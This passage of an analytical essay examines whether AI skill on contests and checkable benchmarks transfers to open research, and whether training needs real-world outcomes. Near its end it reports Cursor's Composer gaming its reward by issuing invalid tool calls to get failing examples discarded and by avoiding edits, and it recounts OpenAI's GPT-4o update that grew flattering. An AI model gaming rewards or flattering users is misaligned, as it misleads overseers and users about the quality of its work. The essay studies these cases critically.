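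These contestants were already among their countries' best, and most had probably trained hard, yet their scores still helped predict their research. This is evidence against the view that contest skill and research skill have little to do with each other. But the study doesn't show which of Sutskever's students does better, because it compares scores, not hours of practice. His story implies that among contestants with equal scores, those who practised less would later do more research.

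The study also does not show that olympiad training makes people better researchers. The children who score highest may simply have the most mathematical talent. To find out what the training does, researchers have to give it to some people and compare them with people who did not get it. Psychologists have done this with games.

Sala and Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (2016). Pupils who took lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation more on school subjects and cognitive tests than pupils who did not. But most of the studies compared chess with no extra activity, so some of the gain could have come from attention and novelty. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), which also covered music lessons and memory training, Sala and Gobet found smaller benefits in studies with better control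 groups. In 2018, Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet reported that video-game training had almost no effect on cognitive ability.

In these studies, an active control group, which gets some other kind of training, helps show whether a gain came from the specific training being tested, just as a run with random rewards helps show whether a language model's gain came from accurate rewards.

The human studies suggest that contest scores can reflect an ability that practising games does little to build. If the same were true of language models, training them on contests would do little to improve their research ability. But the pupils typically had only tens of hours of chess, and language models get far more training. The models in earlier experiments also showed some transfer to unfamiliar tasks, so we can't assume the human result applies to language models.

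### Problems with known answers and open problems

GPT-6 Astra's scores on two sets of maths problems are very different. One set, FrontierMath Tier 4, consists of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote so that a program could check the final answer. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems.

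The other set consists of problems that nobody had solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses the 68 that Bloom found most interesting and difficult among the 652 still open in August 2026. A solution must be a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

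The two sets differ in what people already knew. Both have a verifier, and people chose the problems in both, so neither factor can explain the gap. Whoever writes a Tier 4 problem knows the answer, so there is at least one way to reach it. Everyone who had tried the Erdős problems had failed, including people who had been using AI systems on the list since 2025. Bloom therefore couldn't pick any problem that earlier models had solved.

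The Erdős test is also harder than solving the problem alone, because the proof must be formalised in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages as a written proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite. A model might have the right idea and run out of money while formalising it.

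Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more problems, for a total of five. It solved one in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and the last two in one of three each. Astra failed all 172 attempts at the other problems. If it had a 1.7% chance of success on each of those attempts, it would have had about a 95% chance of at least one success, so more attempts at the same problems would probably have added little. All these attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

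The figure of 2 out of 68 is for one model on a small budget, and it was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, counted 17 solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a newer OpenAI model.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of these problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 6% led to a claimed full solution. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000.

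Most of the results are general proofs, which require an argument that works for every case. Only 21% are counterexamples, which can be found in some cases by searching through enough possibilities. If the proofs hold up, the model can at least sometimes choose a productive approach to problems that experts had failed to solve. This is much harder than choosing an approach in an exam, where the syllabus narrows the options.

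Outside checking has found few fatal errors so far, but it covers only part of the release. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had broken an argument in one of them and a construction the other two depended on. OpenAI also repaired 14 more. Accounts differ on who caught the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts for the three withdrawals. In late November, Infobae still counted only three withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs without a Lean version, which are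 more than half.

Checking is especially important when the success rate is low. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems and solves 372, and its checks wrongly pass 5% of its failures. It would report about 181 false solutions alongside the 372 true ones, so about a third of its reported solutions would be wrong. Lean brings the rate of false acceptance close to zero for the 42% of results that come with a complete formal proof.

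Earlier in 2026, a test called First Proof had shown how models behave without such a filter. Mathematicians gave AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, said the models together solved perhaps eight but also produced thousands of pages of rubbish, with mistakes hidden in long calculations. The models in that round were older, so the ratio of correct solutions to rubbish has probably improved.

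Even with Lean, a person has to check that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians wanted to solve. When Leech and colleagues published their analysis, nobody had confirmed this for the October results. The question had already come up with the same model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the one in the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs.

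A later result was checked more fully. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists spent two weeks on it and said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean code corresponds to the right problem, but they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

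The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, though it was very complex, and thinks ten people like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. If Witten is right, the model did an enormous amount of work in a direction that a person had already found. He guesses that a solution to the other half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, is still far off.

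### Who chose the questions

The October release gives little evidence of whether the model can choose a good question. OpenAI posed the 4,000 problems, but it has published prompts for only ten of the results. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model poses its own problems. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae.

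If they are right, the model may already be helping to choose problems. Outsiders can't judge how well it chooses without also seeing the problems that led nowhere, because a model that picks fruitful questions looks the same as one that picks at random if only the successes are published. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the failures, which number in the thousands.

Another episode suggests that choosing which problem to ask about can be the bottleneck. In August OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* relays a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then proved one of these results in an ordinary chat window. Both models were already available, so people could have had the proof earlier if anyone had asked. But anyone who asked after the announcement already knew that an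 AI system could solve the problem and which way the answer went.

There is little direct testimony about models' taste in problems, and it is unfavourable. Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that AI systems were not very good at finding problems for one of Epoch's benchmarks, which needs interesting unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. He acknowledged that these requirements are unnatural, and he was describing models from before Astra.

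Judging whether a result is new can be just as hard, for people as well as models. In October 2025, a manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems as open, had missed. Because the solutions were correct, testing them for correctness would not have revealed that they were already known.

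### Research without an answer key

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) introduces a test with no verifier, called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good, unpublished research paper, so it can't have read the answer. The paper's own authors then grade the agent's work.

Kirgis and colleagues ran two such evaluations, using papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each paper. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

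The agents did not have to choose a question, so they must have failed later, in designing tests, judging results or deciding what to pursue next. This fits the chain example, in which the overall success rate is low despite near-perfect engineering.

Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the graders were not neutral. Someone who has spent months answering a question may undervalue an answer that takes a different route. The study also has no human comparison, and another team of researchers with six days and no knowledge of the original paper might have failed as well. Both models predate Astra.

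Anthropic reported a much better result in August 2026. Its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to stop models from behaving badly, mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. Like the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, they did experimental work on AI models. But a target failure is a specific behaviour that researchers want to remove. Once someone has named it, the goal is clear, and the agents can measure whether the behaviour becomes rarer after each attempt.

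The contrast only weakly supports the idea that a clear, measurable goal makes the difference. The projects used different agents and problems, and Anthropic was reporting on its own system. Removing a known fault may also be easier than answering a conference paper's main question, whatever the feedback. The mitigations would be more impressive if they also worked on related failures the agents had not been trying to fix.

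### The laboratories' own measures

AI companies have begun to publish their own figures on how much of their research AI performs. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led.

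Claude's share of research work can rise because it takes over existing work or because it does additional work. Suppose researchers complete 100 pieces of work a month and then give Claude 35 more, perhaps routine experiments that nobody previously had time for. Claude's share becomes 26%, although the researchers still do everything they did before. The share would be the same if Claude had instead taken over 26 of the original 100, including some of the most important. The figure is strong evidence that agents can now run many pieces of work from start to finish, but it doesn't show which stages of research they have mastered.

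OpenAI makes a narrower claim in *Research acceleration* (2026). It says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The definition includes human direction, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. People also help keep projects on course. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

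### Deciding when to stop

In most tests of AI systems, the model can't decide when to stop. In the Erdős benchmark, the software keeps the agent working until it has a verified proof or runs out of money or time. A mathematician with 68 hard problems and the same total budget might have dropped 50 of them on the first day and spent the money on the rest. Astra might have done the same if the rules had allowed it.

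A precise goal also makes it easy to know when to stop. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski suggested that models do well on MirrorCode, where they rebuild a program, because they can always measure their progress against the specification. They can keep working through many times more text than they can take in at once. An open research question has no such measure, so after a week without progress, a researcher may not be able to tell whether the approach is hopeless or needs another week.

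Sutskever thinks models may need a better value function, an estimate of the final result like the one AlphaZero's network makes for each position. With a good one, a model could recognise a dead end and learn to avoid the step that led there before the whole attempt is graded. In the same conversation, he described a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man still did well on tests and small puzzles but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions give people a rough value function. One case, retold from memory, can't establish that, but it is an example of someone who still did well on tests after losing practical judgement.

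He also believes that models could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. If he's right, today's methods could teach a model when to give up, but they might need an impractical number of long projects.

### How far a checkable goal explains the pattern

Skill at tests transfers most clearly to carrying out the work. Agents trained on coding problems now do the engineering for real experiments, and models with extensive maths training can work through very long proofs. Skill at choosing an approach transfers in mathematics, since the October results would otherwise be hard to explain, but Kirgis and colleagues' two projects show much less sign of it. Models judge results well when they can rely on a verifier for most of the judging. No public test shows transfer to choosing questions or knowing when to stop, mainly because hardly any test leaves those decisions to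 the model.

A checkable goal explains much of this. When failures can be identified and discarded, a model that succeeds one time in ten still produces results steadily, and the failures waste only computing time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Erdős problems have a perfect verifier and Astra still failed on nearly all of them. Some problems need an idea that the model doesn't produce, however many attempts it makes.

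A verifier may help because the model can consult it during the research, or because the model practised with verifiers during training and learned habits that suit such tasks. The two usually occur together, since developers train most on the fields where checking is easy. Researchers could separate them by repeating Kirgis and colleagues' evaluations with the same agents, this time letting them run a scoring program, written by the original authors for their question, as often as they liked. If the agents then succeeded, they had lacked feedback during the work. If they still failed, they would need either more of the ability they already have or practice at research itself, with whatever feedback the real world provides.

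## The case for and against needing real-world outcomes

Training on the results of real research might produce better research agents, but those results are slow and expensive to get. Developers might be able to use something else, depending on what they need the results for. Suppose an agent writes renewal offers for a software company, and each customer decides 90 days later whether to renew. Someone who says this agent needs real-world outcomes could be making any of three claims.

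- The training claim is that the agent can't become good at writing offers unless its training rewards it for actual renewals.
- The checking claim is that the agent could learn from text, simulated customers or expert marking, but its developer can't know whether that worked without sending offers to real customers.
- The deployment claim is that the agent has to keep learning from real customers after release, because they differ between companies and change over time. This is continual learning.

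Testing an agent on real outcomes takes much less feedback than training it on them. Suppose the current agent keeps 50% of customers and a new version keeps 60%. With about 390 customers per version, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. All the offers can go out on the same day, so the test takes 90 days. Training might take thousands of updates, each depending on the results of the one before.

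The claim that real-world outcomes are needed for checking an agent is the hardest to deny. METR had to ask project maintainers to learn that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. But checking can turn into training. A developer who tries fifty versions of an agent on customers and keeps the one with the highest renewal rate has used renewals to shape the agent, even if no reward ever depended on them.

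### Reed's argument from practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues in detail for the training claim. He introduces the essay as bombastic and often flippant. He is responding to people who expect that AI systems able to do AI research would soon become superhuman at everything else, even inside a data centre with little contact with the rest of the economy.

Reed starts from the premise that nobody gets good at most things without practice. He points out that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being close to able to practise law, and still lose consistently at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which says an engineer spends a week on each environment to fix one observed failure in a frontier model. Reed argues that if reinforcement learning generalised well, AI companies would have demonstrated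 it by now.

These examples support the need for practice, but not necessarily in the real world, since a computer can supply endless practice at tic-tac-toe. The argument for real outcomes depends on Reed's next premise, that for most work the practice data do not exist. The web is full of writing about negotiation and fundraising, but it rarely records the steps people took. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary rather than games. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. He asks how good models would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and argues that most other tasks lack data in the same way.

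Reed adds that learning more from each example would not help if there are no relevant examples. He argues that simulated practice would not help either, because a system that does not yet understand a task can't judge whether its simulated attempts are getting better, and because some of the information doesn't exist until people act. For the second point, he draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge that no single planner holds. Until a product goes on sale, millions of potential buyers have not revealed what they would pay for it, so no simulator could contain that information.

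He concludes that a system improving itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence. An AI company could gather the missing data itself, for example by building factories and fitting the workers with cameras and motion sensors, but it would then be doing business in the real economy, which is slow and expensive.

The argument from markets supports the deployment claim better than the training claim. A shopkeeper who moves to a new town doesn't know what people there will buy, but she knows to find out by stocking a little of everything and watching what sells. She needs the town's customers to run the shop well, but she learned this method somewhere else. An AI system might learn the same method from simulated towns, even if none of them matched a real one.

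Reed anticipates this objection. He doubts that researchers in a data centre could develop a very good learning method without a diverse set of real problems to test it on, because they couldn't tell which of two methods was better. DeepMind's AdA agent, which learned to explore by practising on generated tasks, is a partial counterexample. But Reed could fairly ask how anyone would know that its method worked outside the generated world. That would be an argument for testing on real problems, which requires far less contact with the world than training on them.

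### Judging an action by what happens next

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known case for learning from the world. It argues that AI developers are running out of high-quality human data in mathematics, coding and science, and that such data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mostly from experience, meaning data they generate by acting in an environment and observing the results.

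One of their examples is a cake recipe. An expert can read the recipe and predict whether the cake will be good, or someone can eat the cake and report how it tasted. Both are human feedback, but only the person who eats the cake reports a consequence. If an expert underrates an unusual recipe that people would love, training on the expert's ratings makes the agent less likely to suggest it. The agent's recipes then can't get much better than the expert's judgement, however long it trains.

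Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to science. An agent that learned to reason from texts written a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and one that learned from texts written 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their theories. Silver and Sutton argue that without contact with reality, an agent will only repeat existing knowledge.

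An agent rewarded for a single measurement, such as a user's step count, may pursue it at the expense of everything else. To avoid this, Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to the user's goal. If someone asks to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps into one score, which the agent learns to raise. The user's reports of satisfaction then adjust how the network combines the measurements. A little human feedback can thus guide a lot of learning, although Silver and Sutton concede that this doesn't guarantee the agent will do what people want.

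"Welcome to the Era of Experience" calls rewards "grounded" if they come from the environment. This category is broader than real-world outcomes and includes exam results and the strength of a material in a simulator. The paper's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The rewards for all this experience came from the proof checker. The paper therefore makes a strong case against relying on human opinion, but it supports the need for real outcomes mainly in fields where no program can work out the consequences of an action.

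### A world bigger than the agent

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis" as the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating the approximation. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

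The hypothesis gives a reason for continual learning that would hold even if the world never changed. Suppose the renewal agent can remember the habits of only 100 customers. The company has 10,000, but the agent deals with only 100 each month. If its knowledge is fixed at release, it can know 1% of the customers well or treat everyone as average. An agent that keeps learning can replace the habits of last month's customers with those of this month's, and will do better even though no customer has changed. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version in which any agent faces such a limit, whatever its capacity, because it is part of the environment.

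One reply is that the agent could keep files on all 10,000 customers and read the ones it needs. Its parameters would stay the same, as AdA's did, and it would store everything new it learned in its notes. Silver and Sutton would count this as learning, since they include adaptation within a model's context. The hypothesis is therefore good evidence that a fixed body of knowledge won't be enough, but it doesn't settle whether developers must retrain the model or only give it a good memory.

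Oak Lab's founders want the model itself to keep changing. They aim to build a trillion-parameter system that learns continually on only 20 watts of power. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his earlier design, in which each parameter has its own learning rate and the system learns those rates as it runs. Xi and colleagues' agents learned five environments in turn and forgot very little, so forgetting may also be a smaller problem than people once feared, at least over short sequences.

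### Learning on the job

Patel bases the deployment claim on what makes employees valuable. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he recounts a dinner at which a biologist described examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that a model could easily be trained to solve. Patel thinks this reply misses the value of employees, who can learn each task from a colleague's explanation or from practice. It would be impractical for a laboratory to build one training pipeline for the way it prepares its slides, then another for the next small task.

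It might still be more efficient to teach a skill once, during training, than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers. But he thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on knowledge of a particular company, which no central training run could include.

Some people expect automated AI researchers to solve the problem of learning from experience. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. This is his weakest argument, because inventors often build machines that do things the inventors can't. It also looks weaker after October 2026, when an OpenAI model produced apparent solutions to hundreds of open maths problems. But a new learning method would be harder to verify than a proof, so verification is again the bottleneck.

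The macrophage example also shows that continual learning does not require real-world outcomes. If the biologist tells the model that a dot is the wrong shape, the model learns from a person's judgement. It would learn from an outcome if it found out months later that a diagnosis based on the slide was wrong. Most feedback at work is probably this kind of personal judgement, like the biologist's correction, and it usually arrives within minutes.

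When he wrote, Patel expected progress to be gradual and human-level continual learning to be perhaps five to ten years away. Several new companies are working on it, including Adaption Labs and Core Automation (Fortune, 2026). Core Automation's founder, Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, thinks models will remain limited as long as they can't learn directly from data as they work (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*).

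### What written records leave out

The simplest reply to all these arguments is that pretraining data already includes many real-world outcomes. Clinical trials, company accounts, accident reports and court judgments record what people did and what happened next, and a model can learn from an experiment without anyone repeating it.

Reed answers that most text about a task leaves out the steps involved in doing it. He concedes that useful records exist outside the public web. He says European industry holds a rich stockpile of data, and thinks organisations with detailed records of real work have more bargaining power with AI companies than they realise. This concession weakens his argument, because a developer who could buy the records would not have to deploy a model to get them.

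Records can also mislead. Suppose 100 companies try a bold pricing strategy, and it works for 20. If journalists write about 15 of the successes and 8 of the 80 failures, a model trained on the articles will learn from 23 cases with a success rate of 65%, when the true rate is 20%. A model could correct for this if it had information about how journalists choose their stories. Working out what would have happened had a company chosen differently is much harder, because nobody observed that. If the model runs its own trial, it can choose which strategies to test and count every result.

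### How far skill in mathematics and coding goes

If general methods of problem-solving transfer, a model could learn them where feedback is easy to get and apply them where it isn't. Amodei makes an optimistic version of this argument by comparison with GPT-2, whose broad training led to abilities nobody had trained for. Reed considers the analogy weak. Xi and colleagues found only weak transfer between agent environments, which mostly supports Reed's view.

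One reader answered Reed by citing grokking, a sudden jump in a network's performance on new problems long after it has mastered its training problems. If generalisation arrives in jumps, today's poor transfer is weak evidence of what more training will do. But as the reader acknowledges, nobody knows how much training it would take to reach such a jump.

Mathematics provides stronger evidence. AlphaProof's training led to a medal-standard result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and newer models have moved on to open research problems. None of this required deploying a system and observing its effects in the world, so the broadest form of the training claim, that every difficult skill depends on real outcomes, is false.

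Reed can accept that, because he already exempts tasks whose substance is text. A proof checker determines whether a proof is correct, and there is no further outcome to observe, as there is when the question is whether a customer stays. Success in mathematics therefore shows that a model can learn a very hard skill from accurate feedback that is easy to get, but not how well it would learn if that feedback were only approximately right.

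Coding is not a clean example of progress without deployment, because AI companies use their own models to write software. Reed notes that Anthropic clearly benefits from being its own customer. Its engineers see which changes work and which cause trouble months later, but outsiders don't know how much of this information feeds back into training.

### How little feedback a fast learner could use

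People do well in new jobs after seeing far fewer examples than a language model would need. A system that learned from as few examples might need only a handful of real-world outcomes, so even if training does require them, that requirement would matter little in practice.

Reed replies that efficiency is useless when there are no relevant data. That is true before deployment, but once the renewal agent has sent its first hundred offers, a fast learner has a hundred results to learn from. Reed also doubts that efficiency has improved as much as people think. He cites analyses attributing most past gains in what models achieve with a given amount of computing to better data, and a smaller share to better learning methods.

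Chance limits how much even a perfect learner can learn from a few outcomes. If one offer keeps 60% of customers and another keeps 50%, and ten customers receive each, the worse offer will keep more customers about a quarter of the time. A learner that sees only who stayed needs to see hundreds of customers to be confident which offer is better.

But the agent could learn more from each customer than whether they stayed. Someone who leaves may explain that the price was fine and the software kept crashing, from which the agent could learn that the offer wasn't the problem. Feedback this detailed is probably part of how people learn so much from so few cases. A fast learner would still need contact with customers, but a few weeks might be enough, after which it would be hard to distinguish from a good new employee.

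### A thousand updates with a 90-day delay

Reed's argument also depends on what he calls serial time: some lessons have to come one after another, and faster computers don't shorten the wait. If a developer waits for each result before making the next update, then ignoring computing time,

total time = number of updates × delay

A thousand updates made one after another take about a week if feedback on each arrives after 10 minutes, and about 246 years if it arrives after 90 days.

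Almost nobody would train a system that way. The company could write to 10,000 customers at once, which would give each update much better evidence. Each result would still take 90 days, but the developer might make a few large updates instead of many small ones, and ten rounds would take only about two and a half years. Patel describes a similar arrangement, based on a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in which many deployed agents learn from their separate jobs and a central model combines what they learn.

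The company could also send out a new batch of offers every day without waiting for earlier results. After the first 90 days, results would arrive daily, and the thousandth update would come after about three years. The drawback is that each update would depend on offers written by an older version of the agent.

| How feedback arrives | Time for 1,000 updates | How old the lessons are |
|---|---|---|
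| One batch at a time, results after 10 minutes | 7 days | Current version |
| One batch at a time, results after 90 days | 246 years | Current version |
| A new batch every day, results after 90 days | 3 years | About 90 updates old |
| A new batch every hour, results after 90 days | 132 days | All from the starting version |
| A new batch every hour, an early indicator after 7 days | 49 days | About 170 updates old |

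With hourly batches and a 90-day delay, the agent writes all thousand batches before the first result comes back. It can learn a lot about its original offers in 132 days, but it never finds out how customers respond to the improved ones. More parallel trials can't fix this, because an agent that learns from its own improvements needs at least a few full rounds of feedback.

Early indicators shorten the rounds. How much a customer uses the software in the first week may predict whether they will renew, so the agent can learn from that prediction without waiting for the decision. DQN used the same idea when it updated each prediction towards a later one. Silver and Sutton expect researchers in the era of experience to revisit such methods, which estimate long-term results from unfinished sequences.

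Under Goodhart's law, an agent trained to raise the indicator might do so without raising renewals. For example, it might learn to send daily reminders that increase use in the first week but annoy people into leaving. The developer can limit the damage by comparing the indicator with actual renewals as they arrive and correcting it when the two diverge. Training then relies on the early indicator, and real outcomes are used mainly to check it.

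Past records can replace some of the rounds. If the company has records of five years of offers and renewals, the agent can start with those on the first day. But the records cover only the kinds of offer that people have tried, and may be misleading even about those. If sales staff gave the biggest discounts to customers who were already unhappy, discounts will appear to drive customers away.

Human careers suggest that a good learner needs fewer than a thousand sequential updates. Someone who waited 90 days for each result before acting again would see only about 160 results in a 40-year career. People still become good at jobs with slow feedback, presumably by relying on colleagues' experience, written records and early signs of trouble.

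The delay is most serious where none of these substitutes works well. Reed's examples include becoming president and fighting a war, which nobody can run a thousand times in parallel. New drugs are an intermediate case. A trial can enrol thousands of patients at once, but following them for five years still takes five years, and an early indicator such as lower cholesterol may not mean longer lives. Silver and Sutton suggest that delays in the physical world may naturally slow AI systems' self-improvement.

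### Experience inside a simulation

Experience and real-world outcomes are different requirements. A model trained on old medical records learns from real outcomes without any experience of its own. AlphaZero learned from the experience of millions of games, but had no contact with anything outside the game. Silver left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, which relies on this difference. WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* reports that the company plans to place agents inside simulations where they learn to achieve goals and work together, though Silver would not describe the simulations.

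In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company's investors Huang and Lin say that its system will learn without pretraining or human data, "in a world built to teach it". They cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned purely from self-play and became far stronger than the version that had studied human games. That is good evidence that a system can do without human examples in Go, where the simulator is the game itself, but no simulator reproduces an economy or a cell so exactly.

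The bet has attracted a lot of money but has not yet produced public results. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. It had no product as of June (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Kahn reported in September that four of the company's new senior recruits were former DeepMind colleagues of David Silver (2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*).

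The plan seems to conflict with Silver's own argument against language models. In WIRED, he argues that a language model released in a society that believed the Earth was flat would retain that error, however much it improved its own code, if it had no way to interact with the real world. But the same society would presumably build a simulation with a flat Earth, and an agent could practise there forever without discovering the mistake. The big world hypothesis implies that even a better-informed society's simulator would leave out most of the world.

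Silver could answer that people often know the rules of a system without knowing what follows from them. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet AlphaZero found strategies that no human player had discovered in centuries. A simulation based on known physics might likewise lead an agent to a material that nobody has thought of. But the agent can't learn from the simulation that the physics is wrong, because that requires someone to make the material and test it.

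## Training on real outcomes and on simulations of them

Some developers already use results from outside the training system to improve a model. They can turn a result into a reward and train the model on it, which changes the model's parameters for everyone who uses it later. They can also put the result in the prompt or in a file of notes. The model can then use it for the current task, but its parameters stay the same, and a new conversation starts without the result unless the notes are included. Only training can cause transfer, although notes may help with a similar task.

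### From a keystroke to a changed model

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains on these keystrokes. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

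0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore pays only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Suppose a programmer has typed the first line of a function. The model samples a suggestion, the editor displays it, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. Cursor records the surrounding code, the suggestion and the reward of 0.75. The training program calculates the small change to each parameter that would make that suggestion more likely in that context, and multiplies the change by 0.75. If the programmer had ignored the suggestion, the program would have multiplied the change by −0.25, making the suggestion less likely. The program combines the changes from many such events, updates the model and sends the new version to users, whose responses supply the next batch.

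The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version, so every training step needs fresh responses. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours per step. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles 25 to 33 million in that time, so a single keystroke has almost no effect.

Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and programmers typed as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which makes the editor less distracting but is a narrower skill than writing better code. Cursor reported no tests on other tasks.

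### What users reward

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its model for larger coding jobs. Composer first trains in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a computer well but not the person directing the work. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor then collects billions of tokens of real use, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It runs tests to catch regressions and can release a new version about every five hours.

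In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These figures come from the company, lack margins of error, and cover only work inside Cursor, where the company wants the improvement. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes the strategy as devoting all of a model's limited capacity to software engineering in that one product.

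Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command. Composer learned to make such requests when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example carried no penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

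Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in front of real users, because they want their work done and complain when it isn't. But complaints protect users only from behaviour they dislike, and a user who enjoys a flattering answer won't report it as a fault. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model more flattering. It later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped weaken the reward that limited flattery.

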